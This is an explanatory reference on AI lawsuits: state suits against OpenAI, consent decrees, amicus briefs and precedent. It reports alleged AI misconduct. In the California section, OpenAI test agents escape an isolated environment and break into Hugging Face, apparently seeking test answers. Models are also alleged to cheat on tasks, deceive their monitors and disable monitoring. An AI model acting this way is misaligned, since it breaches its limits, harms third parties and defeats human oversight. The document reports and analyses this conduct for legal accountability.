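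New Mexico used the same kind of law against Meta, so the approach has already produced large judgments. But *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, compared with eight against OpenAI, and that all of the eight except Arizona's are Republicans.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. These measures may help OpenAI oppose an order governing its future conduct, but they are not a defense against the claim that it misled people earlier.

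Campbell (2026), in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, writes that the suits cover OpenAI's recent trouble with rogue agents as well as the danger to teenagers. Some of the states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Few demands in the AI cases so far have addressed large-scale risk so directly.

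A judge would struggle to write that order, because researchers have no agreed test for alignment, and consumer law mostly concerns what a company sells and what it says about it. A narrower order would fit the law better. It could forbid OpenAI from calling a model safe or aligned unless the company had evidence and kept a record of it.

### California and the break-in at Hugging Face

California's suit stems from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a supposedly isolated environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California says about 700 agents took part in the attack, which it says lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for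 the answers to a test.

In August a group of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI disclose more about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta, who had negotiated safety conditions for OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against both the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls. The safety committee can stop a release, but that power does little about harm a model causes during testing.

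Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and deceived the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes his description of models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them.

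The gap between 80 incidents and 27 is his most striking evidence of deception, but its importance depends on what counts as losing control. An agent opening a forbidden web page and an agent attacking a company might each count as an incident, and OpenAI could say it published the serious ones. A court would need the full list, with dates and consequences, to decide whether the public account was misleading.

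Bonta also relies on material OpenAI chose to publish, including its October report that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring. As in the copyright cases, this gives developers a reason to publish less. But the deception claim gives a company that has already made statements a reason to disclose bad news, because it can be sued for leaving it out. A company that says nothing is harder to accuse of misleading people, which is a good reason for laws like SB 53 that require some disclosure.

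The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers interference with rights a whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. In California, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it injures that person in a special way. Hugging Face might qualify. People who merely depend on a power grid that an agent might attack next would not, but the state can sue on their behalf.

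Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it despite knowing the danger. But in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer does not control its product after selling it.

California's claim avoids the Oklahoma court's objection about control because OpenAI was running the agents itself. That makes it a better nuisance case than Florida's, which is about a chatbot that customers were already using. Whether any nuisance remains is a harder question, because the attack is over and OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring. Bonta therefore needs to use the other incidents to show that the danger continues.

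He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also wants restitution, any profits from the practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted only the 80 incidents as violations, the penalties would total about $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that Florida's complaint values at more than $850 billion. Counting misleading statements as violations could lead to far larger penalties. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. Still, the orders would probably matter more for safety than the money.

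OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, and said the incident had not affected its customers' data or its services. The last point does not answer the complaint, which is largely about danger to people outside OpenAI. If Bonta wins, a court will have recognised that a developer can owe the public a duty while testing a model, before selling or releasing it.

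### Consent decrees as safety rules

Suits like these often settle. The two sides can then ask a judge to turn their agreement into a court order, called a consent decree. If the company breaks it, the judge can hold the company in contempt and fine it until it complies, without a new trial about whether the original conduct was illegal.

Facebook's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows how detailed such an order can be. The FTC concluded that Facebook had broken a 2012 privacy order. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion and follow new rules for 20 years, and a federal judge approved the deal in 2020. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before introducing it, and an independent assessor had to check its privacy program every two years. The company had to report incidents that compromised the data of 500 or more users within 30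 days. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally and risked penalties if he did so falsely.

A decree for OpenAI could follow the same model. It might require an outside expert to test the isolation of OpenAI's research systems before each dangerous evaluation, the company to report to the state whenever an agent escaped, and a named executive to certify that monitoring was working. OpenAI has already promised much of this, and a decree would make those promises legally binding. The reports would also let the state count incidents without relying on what OpenAI chose to publish.

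In a consent decree, parties can agree to more than a judge could have ordered after a trial, as the Supreme Court held in 1986. So OpenAI might accept limits on training self-improving models even if no consumer statute authorises them. Decrees therefore appeal to a state with a serious concern but an uncertain legal theory. They could also let a public official and a company write important safety rules without a court deciding that the law requires them, and without any obligation to consult outside experts. The judge reviews the agreement but usually defers somewhat to the parties.

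Facebook's history also suggests that settlements can be hard to enforce. The FTC reached a second settlement with the company because it thought Facebook had broken the first, and in 2023 it accused Facebook of failing to comply fully with the second. An assessor can find a fault only if the company provides honest records and the assessor understands the system. Both conditions may be harder to meet with AI agents that can hide what they do.

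### One company, many elected plaintiffs

A settlement with OpenAI would bind only that company. Its competitors could copy the terms to avoid being sued, but they would have no duty to. OpenAI has repeatedly asked for rules that cover "the entire AI industry." Such a request is convenient for a defendant, but OpenAI is right about this weakness. Florida's motion cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm, but the state asked for an order against only OpenAI.

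The states may have good reasons to start with OpenAI, whose agents carried out the July attack and whose chatbot has an enormous number of users. But attorneys general also choose cases that voters will notice. On November 3, less than three weeks after the eight states sued, six of them held elections for attorney general, as did Florida and California. The allegations may still be true, and officials from both parties have now sued. But the elections help explain why most of the complaints feature children so prominently, and why a less visible danger may not draw lawsuits until there is an incident as dramatic as the July attack.

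The states could also win incompatible orders. OpenAI could give only users in Florida a chatbot that never writes "I", and it could set different age limits in Iowa and Arizona. But it cannot train a separate frontier model for each state, so one state's limit on training would in practice apply to people in all fifty, most of whom could not vote for the official who requested it.

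## Who is heard in AI cases, and who is not

The attorneys general suing OpenAI can act for people whom AI might harm, but few other plaintiffs can. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) analysed 559 federal court opinions to find out who goes to court over AI and what they argue about. Their study covers ordinary disputes that never make the news, such as a patent case over dashboard cameras, but it misses most chatbot suits.

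### What federal AI cases are about

In April 2026 Yu and Hutson searched a government archive for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. They found 727, the oldest from 2006. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. The team developed its categories by reading five batches of ten opinions, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the rest. People rechecked 50 of the opinions, and their agreement with GPT-5's topic labels scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

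The largest category, with 217 opinions, covers the use of AI in litigation itself and has little to do with the dangers of AI. Most of these opinions are about people who filed documents that a chatbot had written. Assunção (2025), in *Beyond Regulation*, found something similar in 500 cases from 39 jurisdictions, where disputes over the legal profession's use of AI outnumbered those over intellectual property by 92 to 56.

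Of the other 342 US opinions, 135 concern intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, 43 data protection, 22 discrimination and 18 competition. Only the remaining 38 fall under what Yu and Hutson call harmful conduct, which includes negligence, and some of those are commercial, such as a company's complaint that others had used its AI service without paying. But a few are plainly about safety. In the litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, one allegation is that Uber's software had rated a ride as high-risk, yet the company neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger.

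Companies were defendants in 265 of the 342 cases. Yu and Hutson counted 150 cases brought by individuals and 138 by companies, although they describe companies as the most frequent plaintiffs. Many of the companies were suing each other, and in 57 of the intellectual property cases both sides owned AI technology. Investors brought 23 cases and government bodies 21. The remaining ten came from a group that combines nonprofits with universities, honor societies and religious organisations, so a charity that wants to protect the public from AI hardly ever appears as a plaintiff in these opinions.

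The study's percentages are based on different totals, so anyone quoting one should check which total it uses. Intellectual property accounts for 24 percent of all 559 opinions, but for 29 percent of the 469 used in the study's summary table and in its comparison with reported incidents. The percentages for litigants and technologies leave out the 217 opinions about AI in litigation, so they are based on 342 opinions. In one place Yu and Hutson give those 217 opinions as 27 percent, although they are 39 percent of 559. A total of 469 would make sense if there were only 127 such opinions, so the table may come from an earlier count.

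### The missing safety cases

Yu and Hutson started from a list of policy problems by the law professor Ryan Calo, which included "safety and certification". They found no litigation of that kind and dropped the category. This is the study's most striking result for AI safety, but it is easy to overstate. GPT-5 could not have found any such cases afterwards, because its list of labels did not include safety. It would have put a suit over a dangerous product under harmful conduct. People do sue over danger, as the Uber case shows, but Yu and Hutson saw nobody ask a federal court to certify AI systems as safe, which would be an odd request.

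Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuses of AI. About 26 percent of its incidents involve safety failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination makes up 15 percent of the incidents but 5 percent of the opinions. Intellectual property makes up 29 percent of the opinions but accounts for just two of nearly a thousand incidents. Yu and Hutson conclude that federal litigation depends less on where AI does harm than on which harms existing laws recognise.

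That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison is rough. The database sorts incidents by what went wrong, while lawyers sort cases by the legal claim, so the same crash could be a system failure in one list and negligence in the other. A single researcher matched the categories. Also, few people would think to report a patent dispute as an AI incident.

The figures for discrimination are more informative because both lists include that category. Yu and Hutson attribute the gap partly to a need to prove intentional discrimination. Constitutional claims do require that proof, but federal employment law also allows claims based on discriminatory effects. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is bringing such a claim against a company whose hiring software allegedly disfavors people over 40. The software's opacity may be a bigger obstacle, since rejected applicants rarely know what it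 did.

The study's sources exclude state courts, so they leave out many injury cases. The coordinated ChatGPT suits are in a California state court, and most of the state attorneys general have also sued in state courts. A search for "artificial intelligence" can also miss an opinion that refers only to an "algorithm", and cases that settle before a judge writes an opinion are not counted. Including state courts would almost certainly increase harmful conduct's share of the cases.

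### Nine disputes compared

The table shows who took part in the disputes this reference covers in detail. A dash means that outside briefs have not been prominent in that case so far.

| Dispute | Parties | Outside briefs | Safety interests heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bouck v. Meta* (Section 230) | People who lost money to scams against Meta | – | Injured users, though the injury was financial |
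| *Garcia* | A mother against Character Technologies, its founders and Google | Youth groups; the judge refused free speech, digital rights and technology trade groups | Injured users |
| ChatGPT injury cases | Families and injured people against OpenAI | – | Injured users and injured third parties |
| *Ross*, *Bartz*, *Kadrey* | Publishers and authors against AI developers | Publishers' groups against digital rights and technology groups, in the related *Mosaic* case | None |
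| *In re OpenAI* | News publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft | 56 briefs, mostly from publishers, creative workers, technology companies, libraries and scholars | None clearly, though one AI policy group filed |
| *xAI v. Bonta* | xAI against California | Safety, privacy, child protection, free speech and copyright groups; AI researchers | The public, mainly as consumers |
| *Anthropic v. Department of War* | Anthropic against the federal government | AI company employees, former officers and judges, trade associations, human rights groups; one think tank for the government | The public and third parties |
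| *Musk v. OpenAI* | A donor against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft | Encode and Delaware's attorney general; the judge refused former employees | The public, in a brief the judge did not discuss |
| State lawsuits | Ten states against OpenAI | – | Users and the public, through elected officials |

Several groups have spoken for safety in these cases. Injured users have sued, and so have some injured third parties, such as the estate of Suzanne Adams. The public has had a say through state officials and in several briefs.

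A party has much more power in a case than someone who only files a brief, because a party decides what to ask for, can demand evidence, and can appeal or settle. Apart from the states, everyone who raised large-scale risk had to do it in a lawsuit about something else, and the judges could usually rule without considering that risk.

### Why some people are missing

People who face a large-scale risk from AI usually lack standing. Yu and Hutson point out that negligence law also generally requires actual harm, so a near miss gives nobody a claim. If an AI agent got into a power station's controls and engineers stopped it in time, the people living nearby would have no negligence case, even in a state with looser standing rules. They could file an amicus brief, but only if somebody else had sued.

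Injured users may also be kept out of court because many online services' terms require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. Yu and Hutson found that defendants repeatedly rely on such clauses. Arbitrators usually work in private and set no precedents, so other users learn little from their decisions. The clauses generally do not bind third parties, who never agreed to them. Children can often get out of contracts too, which may be one reason parents' suits have been so prominent.

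Cost keeps people out of court when their claims would not bring in much money. Lawyers for bereaved families often work for a share of the damages, but the client may still have to pay the other expenses, win or lose. *Litigate for impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked donors to cover those expenses for a planned suit against an AI developer. A lawsuit that only asks a company to test its models properly has no damages to share, so donors would have to pay the lawyers too. An amicus brief costs far less than a lawsuit, and Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) give that as a reason why interest groups file so many at the Supreme Court.

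Safety groups have been nearly absent from the copyright cases because a brief achieves little if the judge has no reason to consider its subject. In *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000), Kearney and Merrill note that the Court generally will not address an issue that only an amicus has raised. One exception was *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), in which the Court barred state prosecutors from using illegally seized evidence, a step that only the American Civil Liberties Union, an amicus, had urged. A small organisation would be unwise to count on a similar result, and has better prospects in cases where danger is already a legal issue, such as design defect claims.

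Even when safety is relevant to a case, protective orders often keep a company's internal tests from outside groups, and the lawyers who can see the tests may not need a safety analysis for their own case. Safety groups therefore tend to write about AI in general, which usually helps a judge less than an analysis of the system in dispute.

Few lawyers do this work full time, so a group may also miss a case. Lawyers have to notice a pending decision, find experts and file within days of a party's brief. Publishers and technology companies have trade associations that do this routinely.

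### The groups that file

LASST, the nonprofit that helped write Encode's brief in *Musk*, was set up largely to fill that gap. Tyler Whitmer founded it in 2024 after more than 15 years as a commercial litigator, according to AIWI's *LASST*. Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) calls it the first nonprofit to specialise in lawsuits for the safe development of AI. It is tiny, with revenue of about $756,000 for 2024 and three officers, two of them unpaid, according to Lucido's *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and*, a page of tax data.

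LASST mostly works through other people's lawsuits. Whitmer wrote a brief in one of the first cases about AI agents, and LASST monitors cases such as *Mobley* for rulings it can use. Outside AI, it brought together virologists and epidemiologists to file briefs in lawsuits over the origins of COVID-19, arguing for outcomes that would discourage dangerous research on pathogens. LASST also runs a fund that pays legal costs for AI company insiders who report safety problems. The fund may prove as useful as the briefs, because insiders can describe evidence that outsiders never see.

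Tech Justice Law instead represents people who have already suffered harm. Its *Ensuring AI Safety* sets out the premise that conduct that would be illegal for a person should stay illegal when software carries it out. In May 2026, Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center and a project at Yale Law School sued OpenAI over a fatal overdose. The same week, Tech Justice Law published a framework for the orders that courts might make in chatbot and social media cases. Such guidance is valuable because a judge who finds a chatbot defective still has to decide what the company should change.

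The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for less harmful technology, supports similar cases. Its *Policy in Action* describes how it helped launch suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google in the hope of setting precedents. EPIC, the privacy group, works on a broader range of issues. ProPublica's *Electronic Privacy Information Center* shows that EPIC took in $3.03 million in 2024 and spent $3.37 million across all its work, not just AI.

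Several of these groups depend partly on the same donor. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), evaluators advising Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, recommended $516,000 for Encode, $468,000 for the Center for Humane Technology and $150,000 for LASST. LASST's amount, a third of which depended on other people also giving, was less than half a percent of the $34 million that the evaluators recommended that year. They recommended more than 13 times as much for the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI. Litigation was evidently not a priority in this round, though one donor's choices in one year prove little about funders in general.

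Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so opponents could question the independence of groups he funds when they file briefs against Anthropic's competitors. The appellate rules would not necessarily reveal the connection, because they focus on money given for a particular brief and these grants were for general support. The groups could avoid the problem by disclosing their main donors anyway.

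### Do outside briefs change results?

Most research on this question concerns the Supreme Court. Kearney and Merrill studied every case the Court decided after argument in its 1946 to 1995 terms. They found that a side with one or two briefs could do better if the other side had none, but a larger advantage did not help. Briefs from experienced lawyers seemed to do better. So did briefs supporting the respondent, usually the side that won in the lower court, perhaps because respondents more often had inexperienced lawyers who missed things. Kearney and Merrill cautiously concluded that briefs help when they give judges useful information, and that judges do not simply count supporters.

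*Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making* (Mann and Fronk, 2022) examined about 4,500 amicus filings in 386 Supreme Court cases from the 2013 to 2018 terms. It found that academics and think tanks had more noticeable effects than businesses and trade associations. *The Rise of Scholars' Amicus Briefs* (Feldman, 2026) reports that the justices are citing more briefs by academics, including six in the 2022 decision that overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The number of briefs may also matter in some cases. Legalytics' *Curating Amicus Coalitions* found that, in a sample from the 2022 to 2024 terms, having more briefs was associated with winning, but only in cases that attracted many briefs.

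None of these patterns proves that briefs change votes. Groups may prefer to join a side that already looks likely to win, and justices may cite a brief to support a decision they have already made. Kearney and Merrill found that the briefs the Court cited were no more likely to be on the winning side than those it did not cite.

AI cases are mostly in lower courts, which researchers have studied much less than higher courts. Black (2018), a dissertation on the federal appeals courts, found that the amount of information judges received from amici mattered more than what kind of group supplied it. The AI cases offer limited support for that finding. Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit despite having far more briefs on its side, while in California the employees' brief helped Judge Lin answer a question she had to decide.

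If the information in briefs matters more than how many are filed, a group that can afford only two or three a year should probably avoid the famous cases. The 57th brief in *In re OpenAI* would have added very little, but an obscure appeal over whether a developer must keep its test records might have no other expert brief.

The information also has to be right, and courts are not good at checking it. In *Testimony of Professor Allison Orr Larsen* (2021), Larsen, a law professor who studies amicus briefs, describes how the justices use them as sources of facts. In decisions from 2014 to 2018, she found that half of the justices' citations to amicus briefs were for factual claims, and that the parties had not contested 93 percent of those claims. An earlier study found that the justices usually cited only the brief and not the research behind it.

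Larsen's best-known example is *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), in which the Court upheld a ban on one method of abortion. Justice Anthony Kennedy cited an amicus brief when he wrote that severe depression can follow an abortion. The brief relied on a researcher whose work, according to Larsen, psychologists have consistently refuted. Larsen adds that a group's name often doesn't indicate its views. For example, the American College of Pediatricians, a socially conservative organisation, broke with the similarly named American Academy of Pediatrics over adoption by same-sex couples.

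Briefs about AI could easily go wrong in the same way. A judge who reads that models deceive their developers in a certain share of tests may not know that the tests were designed to elicit deception, or that the models are two generations old. A company's claim that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests deserves the same suspicion. Larsen wants amici to disclose more about themselves and their sources. It would be better still for safety groups to get their evidence into the trial, because the other side can then cross-examine the expert. Larsen considers the Supreme Court unusual in accepting so many untested facts at the last minute.

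### Should safety groups be in court at all?

One objection to hearing from outsiders is that courts should decide only the dispute in front of them. The parties know their own case and have paid lawyers to argue it. Outsiders add work and may lead the judge into questions nobody has properly argued. Richard Posner, then chief judge of the Seventh Circuit, wrote in 1997 that most amicus briefs merely repeated a party's arguments and should not be allowed.

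Posner's complaint is a good reason to reject a repetitive brief, and the wider objection justifies keeping human extinction out of a dispute about song lyrics. But that objection is less convincing when a ruling will guide other cases. Megan Garcia and Character Technologies both had strong reasons to argue about whether chatbot output is speech, but neither had a duty to consider how the answer would affect a rule on dangerous biological information. Even when the law requires a court to consider the public interest, as in *Musk*, both parties may describe that interest in ways that suit them.

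It is also unclear which groups would speak for safety, since they disagree, as they did over Anthropic's limits on military use. Even groups that agree about a danger may want different things. Someone worried about pandemics might want chatbots to refuse more biology questions, while a patients' group might want them to refuse fewer.

Because safety groups disagree, no organisation should present itself as the representative of safety, but their briefs can still be useful. Judges read briefs from both publishers and technology companies, which disagree about nearly everything. A judge can learn more from two safety groups that disagree than from one that goes unchallenged, particularly as parties seldom contest what amici tell the court. The greater danger is that only one view has the money to appear. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), writing that there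 is "no self-interested organization out there devoted to pursuit of the truth" after 14 briefs supported a legal privilege for psychotherapists and their patients and none opposed it.

Many people would say that safety groups should take their case to legislatures rather than courts, and on some questions they are clearly right. Legislators can hold hearings, write rules for the whole industry and act before anybody is hurt, and they answer to voters. Yu and Hutson accept that courts are not equipped to create a general system for certifying AI safety, and a judge who tried to build one from a single lawsuit would probably do it badly.

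A safety group that chooses to work through the legislature can still end up in court. The well-organised interests that file most of the briefs also lobby legislators, and they can challenge a law they failed to stop. xAI, for example, sued to block AB 2013 after California's legislature had debated and passed it. If the groups that supported the law had stayed out of the appeal on principle, the judges would have heard less about the reasons for it.

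## How strongly early rulings bind later ones

Law is subject to path dependence, the tendency of early decisions to shape later ones, so the order in which cases arrive affects the law that results. Who takes part in the early AI cases therefore matters more than it would if judges could easily correct their first rulings. Markets are path dependent too. Once most people had bought computers that ran Microsoft Windows, a better operating system would have struggled to displace it, as Sourgens explains in *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (2016). The tendency may be weaker in AI cases because most of the rulings so far come from trial judges, whose decisions other judges don't have to follow.

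### Three kinds of path dependence

In 2001 Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, divided the phenomenon into three kinds, borrowing from economics, biology and rational choice theory.

Early rulings shape later ones partly through what economists call increasing returns, in which each decision makes the next more likely to take the same form. One reason is that following an earlier ruling takes a judge less work than starting afresh. *Zeran* bound only the courts of one circuit, but each further circuit that accepted its broad reading of Section 230 gave the next a stronger reason to agree. Online services also built their businesses on that reading, which made it harder to abandon.

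Evolutionary path dependence means the law changes little for long periods and then changes quickly. Section 230 fits this pattern too. Courts mostly kept the broad reading for two decades, then from 2021 allowed a series of design claims to proceed. Hathaway stresses that sweeping change happens mainly in these short periods. If AI law is in such a period now, a ruling from 2026 could shape the field more than a better-reasoned one from 2036.

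Sequencing path dependence can arise when at least three people choose among at least three options, because the order in which they consider the options may decide the result. Suppose three appeals judges have to choose a rule for training AI on books. The rule could require developers to get a licence for every book, let them train on any book they have bought, or set no limit. Judge A prefers licences, then purchase, then no limit. Judge B prefers purchase, then no limit, then licences. Judge C prefers no limit, then licences, then purchase, believing a purchase rule would be unworkable.

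If the judges must choose between licences and purchase in the first case, licences win because A and C prefer them. The next case sets licences against no limit, and B and C vote for no limit. If the first case had instead set purchase against no limit, A and B would have chosen purchase, and licences would then have beaten purchase in the second case. The same judges with the same opinions therefore end up with no limit in one order and licences in the other, because precedent stops them from returning to the option they rejected first.

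Real judges are less mechanical than this, and they can persuade each other. But lawyers plan the order of cases. Hathaway's example, as Sourgens recounts, is the litigation strategy that the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, pursued in the lead-up to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation. Nobody planned the order of the AI cases. The first appeals court to rule on AI training happened to hear *Ross*, about a search engine that competed with the company whose text it had copied. If *Kadrey* had been the first case to reach an appeals court, the judges would have started from a generative model whose training the trial judge had found highly transformative.

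Hathaway suggests that courts consider following precedent less strictly where path dependence is especially harmful. Sourgens defends path dependence, arguing that if legal outcomes were the same whatever people argued, people would be governed without being heard. This is a fair defense for anyone who can bring a case, but it offers little to people who lack standing, as most of those facing large-scale risks from AI do.

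### Which disputes end in a ruling

A company that expects many lawsuits can influence which of them produce precedents. Galanter (1974), in *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead*, called such litigants "repeat players" and contrasted them with "one-shotters", such as the victim of a car accident. An insurer that will face the same legal question many times can settle the cases likely to produce an unfavourable rule and fight the others. Most one-shotters will accept a settlement because they want compensation and have little reason to care about the rule. Galanter therefore expected precedents to favour repeat players, even if judges treated both sides alike.

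Galanter gives the example of a law that protected car dealers whose manufacturers had dropped them. A manufacturer could sensibly spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with other dealers. It could appeal when the facts were bad for the dealer and settle when they were good. This produced a run of cases that favoured the manufacturers.

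Suppose a chatbot company faces 20 injury suits and correctly predicts which 8 it would lose. It settles 6 of those 8 and lets judges decide the other 14 suits, winning 12 and losing 2. It therefore lost 14 percent of the decided cases (2 in 14), but would have lost 40 percent (8 in 20) if it had settled none. A judge hearing the next suit would find 12 opinions explaining why such claims fail and only 2 explaining why they succeed.

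The numbers would matter less if one of the two losses reached an appeals court. A single published opinion from that court would outweigh all the trial rulings in its circuit, so the company would have to be careful about which cases it let reach appeal.

Galanter also cautioned that the parties disagree about what the rule is in only a small fraction of cases, and that no company can fight every suit. He added that a company's employees may put their own careers ahead of its long-term interests, and that settlements can work a little like precedents if claimants' lawyers tell each other what they obtained.

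People suing AI companies also have repeat players on their side. The founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Megan Garcia, has over 4,000 clients, according to Hilbert. A lawyer with that many clients has good reason to care about the legal rule a case sets, but each client decides whether to accept a settlement offer, and a grieving parent may prefer to end the case.

George Priest and Benjamin Klein approached the same problem as economists in 1984, asking why anyone goes to trial when both sides could save money by settling. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out their answer. A case goes to trial when the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no settlement would suit both:

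P − D > (C − S) / J

P and D are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. If $1 million is at stake and a trial would cost $300,000 more than settling, the two sides will go to trial only if their estimates differ by more than 30 percentage points.

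The two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ enough to cause a trial mainly in close cases. In Klerman and Lee's illustration, a plaintiff with a borderline case puts that chance at 50 percent, while the defendant, who sees the facts somewhat differently, puts it at 16 percent. That 34-point gap is enough for a trial. If the facts clearly favour the defendant, an equally large disagreement about them produces estimates of about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, so the case settles. The disputes that reach judgment are therefore not a random sample.

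Most of the evidence supports this conclusion, though not always in the way Galanter would predict. In a study of medical malpractice files, 10 percent of claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of claims without one, so the stronger claims were more likely to settle. But in a study of thirteenth-century prosecutions, juries found 82 percent of defendants guilty when the parties had fought the case, and only 37 percent when they had tried to settle. A study of New York City injury cases found little or no selection.

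Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials whatever the law said. This prediction has received only modest support, and it assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, which is unlikely when a company is defending a legal rule as well as its money. When the company has more at stake, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win less than half of trials, and Klerman and Lee report weak evidence that they do win less often.

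### Do the *Garcia* and *Bartz* settlements fit?

*Garcia* partly fits Galanter's account. The defendants faced a bereaved mother and the possibility that an appeals court would agree with Judge Conway. By settling with her and ending four similar suits at the same time, they made sure that no appeals court would use those facts to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

But in 2025 the companies asked Conway to let them appeal, which they probably would not have done if they only wanted to avoid a precedent. Perhaps they wanted the Eleventh Circuit to consider the speech question alone, and became less interested once they could get there only after a trial about a boy's death. They also had ordinary reasons to settle, including bad publicity, possible damages and the use of Google's own research as evidence. The settlement came too late to prevent Conway's ruling, which lawyers in other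 chatbot cases can still cite.

*Bartz* is a better fit for the trade Galanter described. Judge Alsup had ruled for Anthropic on training and against it on the pirated library. The settlement ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could review either ruling, so Anthropic can still cite the one on training. The authors received about $3,000 a work and gave up their chance to overturn that ruling. But concern about precedent probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision to settle, since almost any company facing theoretical damages of over $70 billion would have done the same.

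A company can select its cases this way only if it predicts their outcomes well and the other side accepts its settlement offers. Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction* (2026) reported that TikTok and Snap settled just before the first social media addiction trial. Meta and Google went to trial and lost.

### When delay decides the case

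Courts can also shape the law by ruling late. In May 2026, Wilf-Townsend cited a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies and argued that judges had resolved too few of the main questions. The docket in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI grew from entry 1,082 to entry 1,266 in the first months of that year. Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion in three months of the same year.

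As the industry grows, judges become more reluctant to rule against the methods it depends on. Wilf-Townsend adds that judges often have a choice, because many legal questions about AI have plausible answers on both sides. Each year of delay therefore makes a ruling against those methods more expensive. The essay notes that even in *Bartz*, Alsup imposed liability only for piracy, and it predicts that the Supreme Court will avoid such cases for as long as it can.

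The argument is plausible but hard to prove. Alsup gave legal reasons for his ruling, and nobody knows what he would have decided in 2022. Chhabria did not believe rulings against developers would stop the technology. *Ross* is a poor test, because the company had closed years before it lost and nobody's investment depended on the result. *In re OpenAI* will be a better test, because the defendants have billions of dollars at stake.

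Delay can also hurt developers. Wilf-Townsend's examples include hospitals that put off using AI and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. Without that order, the company would have been harmed while the case moved at the usual pace. Some of that harm occurred anyway, because the D.C. Circuit left the label under the other law in place for months before its main ruling.

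Wilf-Townsend wants legislators to rely less on private lawsuits and more on agency rules, outside auditors and clear safe harbours, meaning conditions under which a company knows it is not liable. Judges could also set faster timetables while still following Schauer's advice to decide narrowly at first. Companies would then get an answer about one product without the court settling the law for all products.

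### Whom each ruling binds

The table ranks the main rulings from strongest to weakest. The trial court rulings all bind only the parties, so those that an appeals court may soon review rank above the others.

| Ruling | Court level | Whom it binds | Could a statute reverse it? | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zeran* (1997) | Federal appeals | Federal courts in five states, from Maryland to South Carolina | Yes, Congress can amend Section 230 | Other circuits accepted it, but courts now allow many design claims |
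| *Anthropic*, D.C. Circuit (2026) | Federal appeals | Later D.C. Circuit panels, which hear all challenges under the 2018 law | Yes, Congress can narrow that law | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| *Ross* (2026) | Federal appeals | Federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware | Yes, Congress can amend copyright law | Lawyers expect attempts to apply it to chatbots |
| *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) | Federal trial | The parties | California can repeal its law, but no statute could rescue it from a final ruling that it is unconstitutional | The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in November |
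| *Anthropic*, California (2026) | Federal trial | The parties | Only the parts that do not rest on the Constitution | The government planned to appeal |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* (2026) | Federal trial | The parties | Yes, for future cases | Musk announced an appeal |
| *Kadrey* (2025) | Federal trial | The parties | Yes | The authors asked for permission to appeal |
| *Bartz* (2025) | Federal trial | The parties | Yes | Settled |
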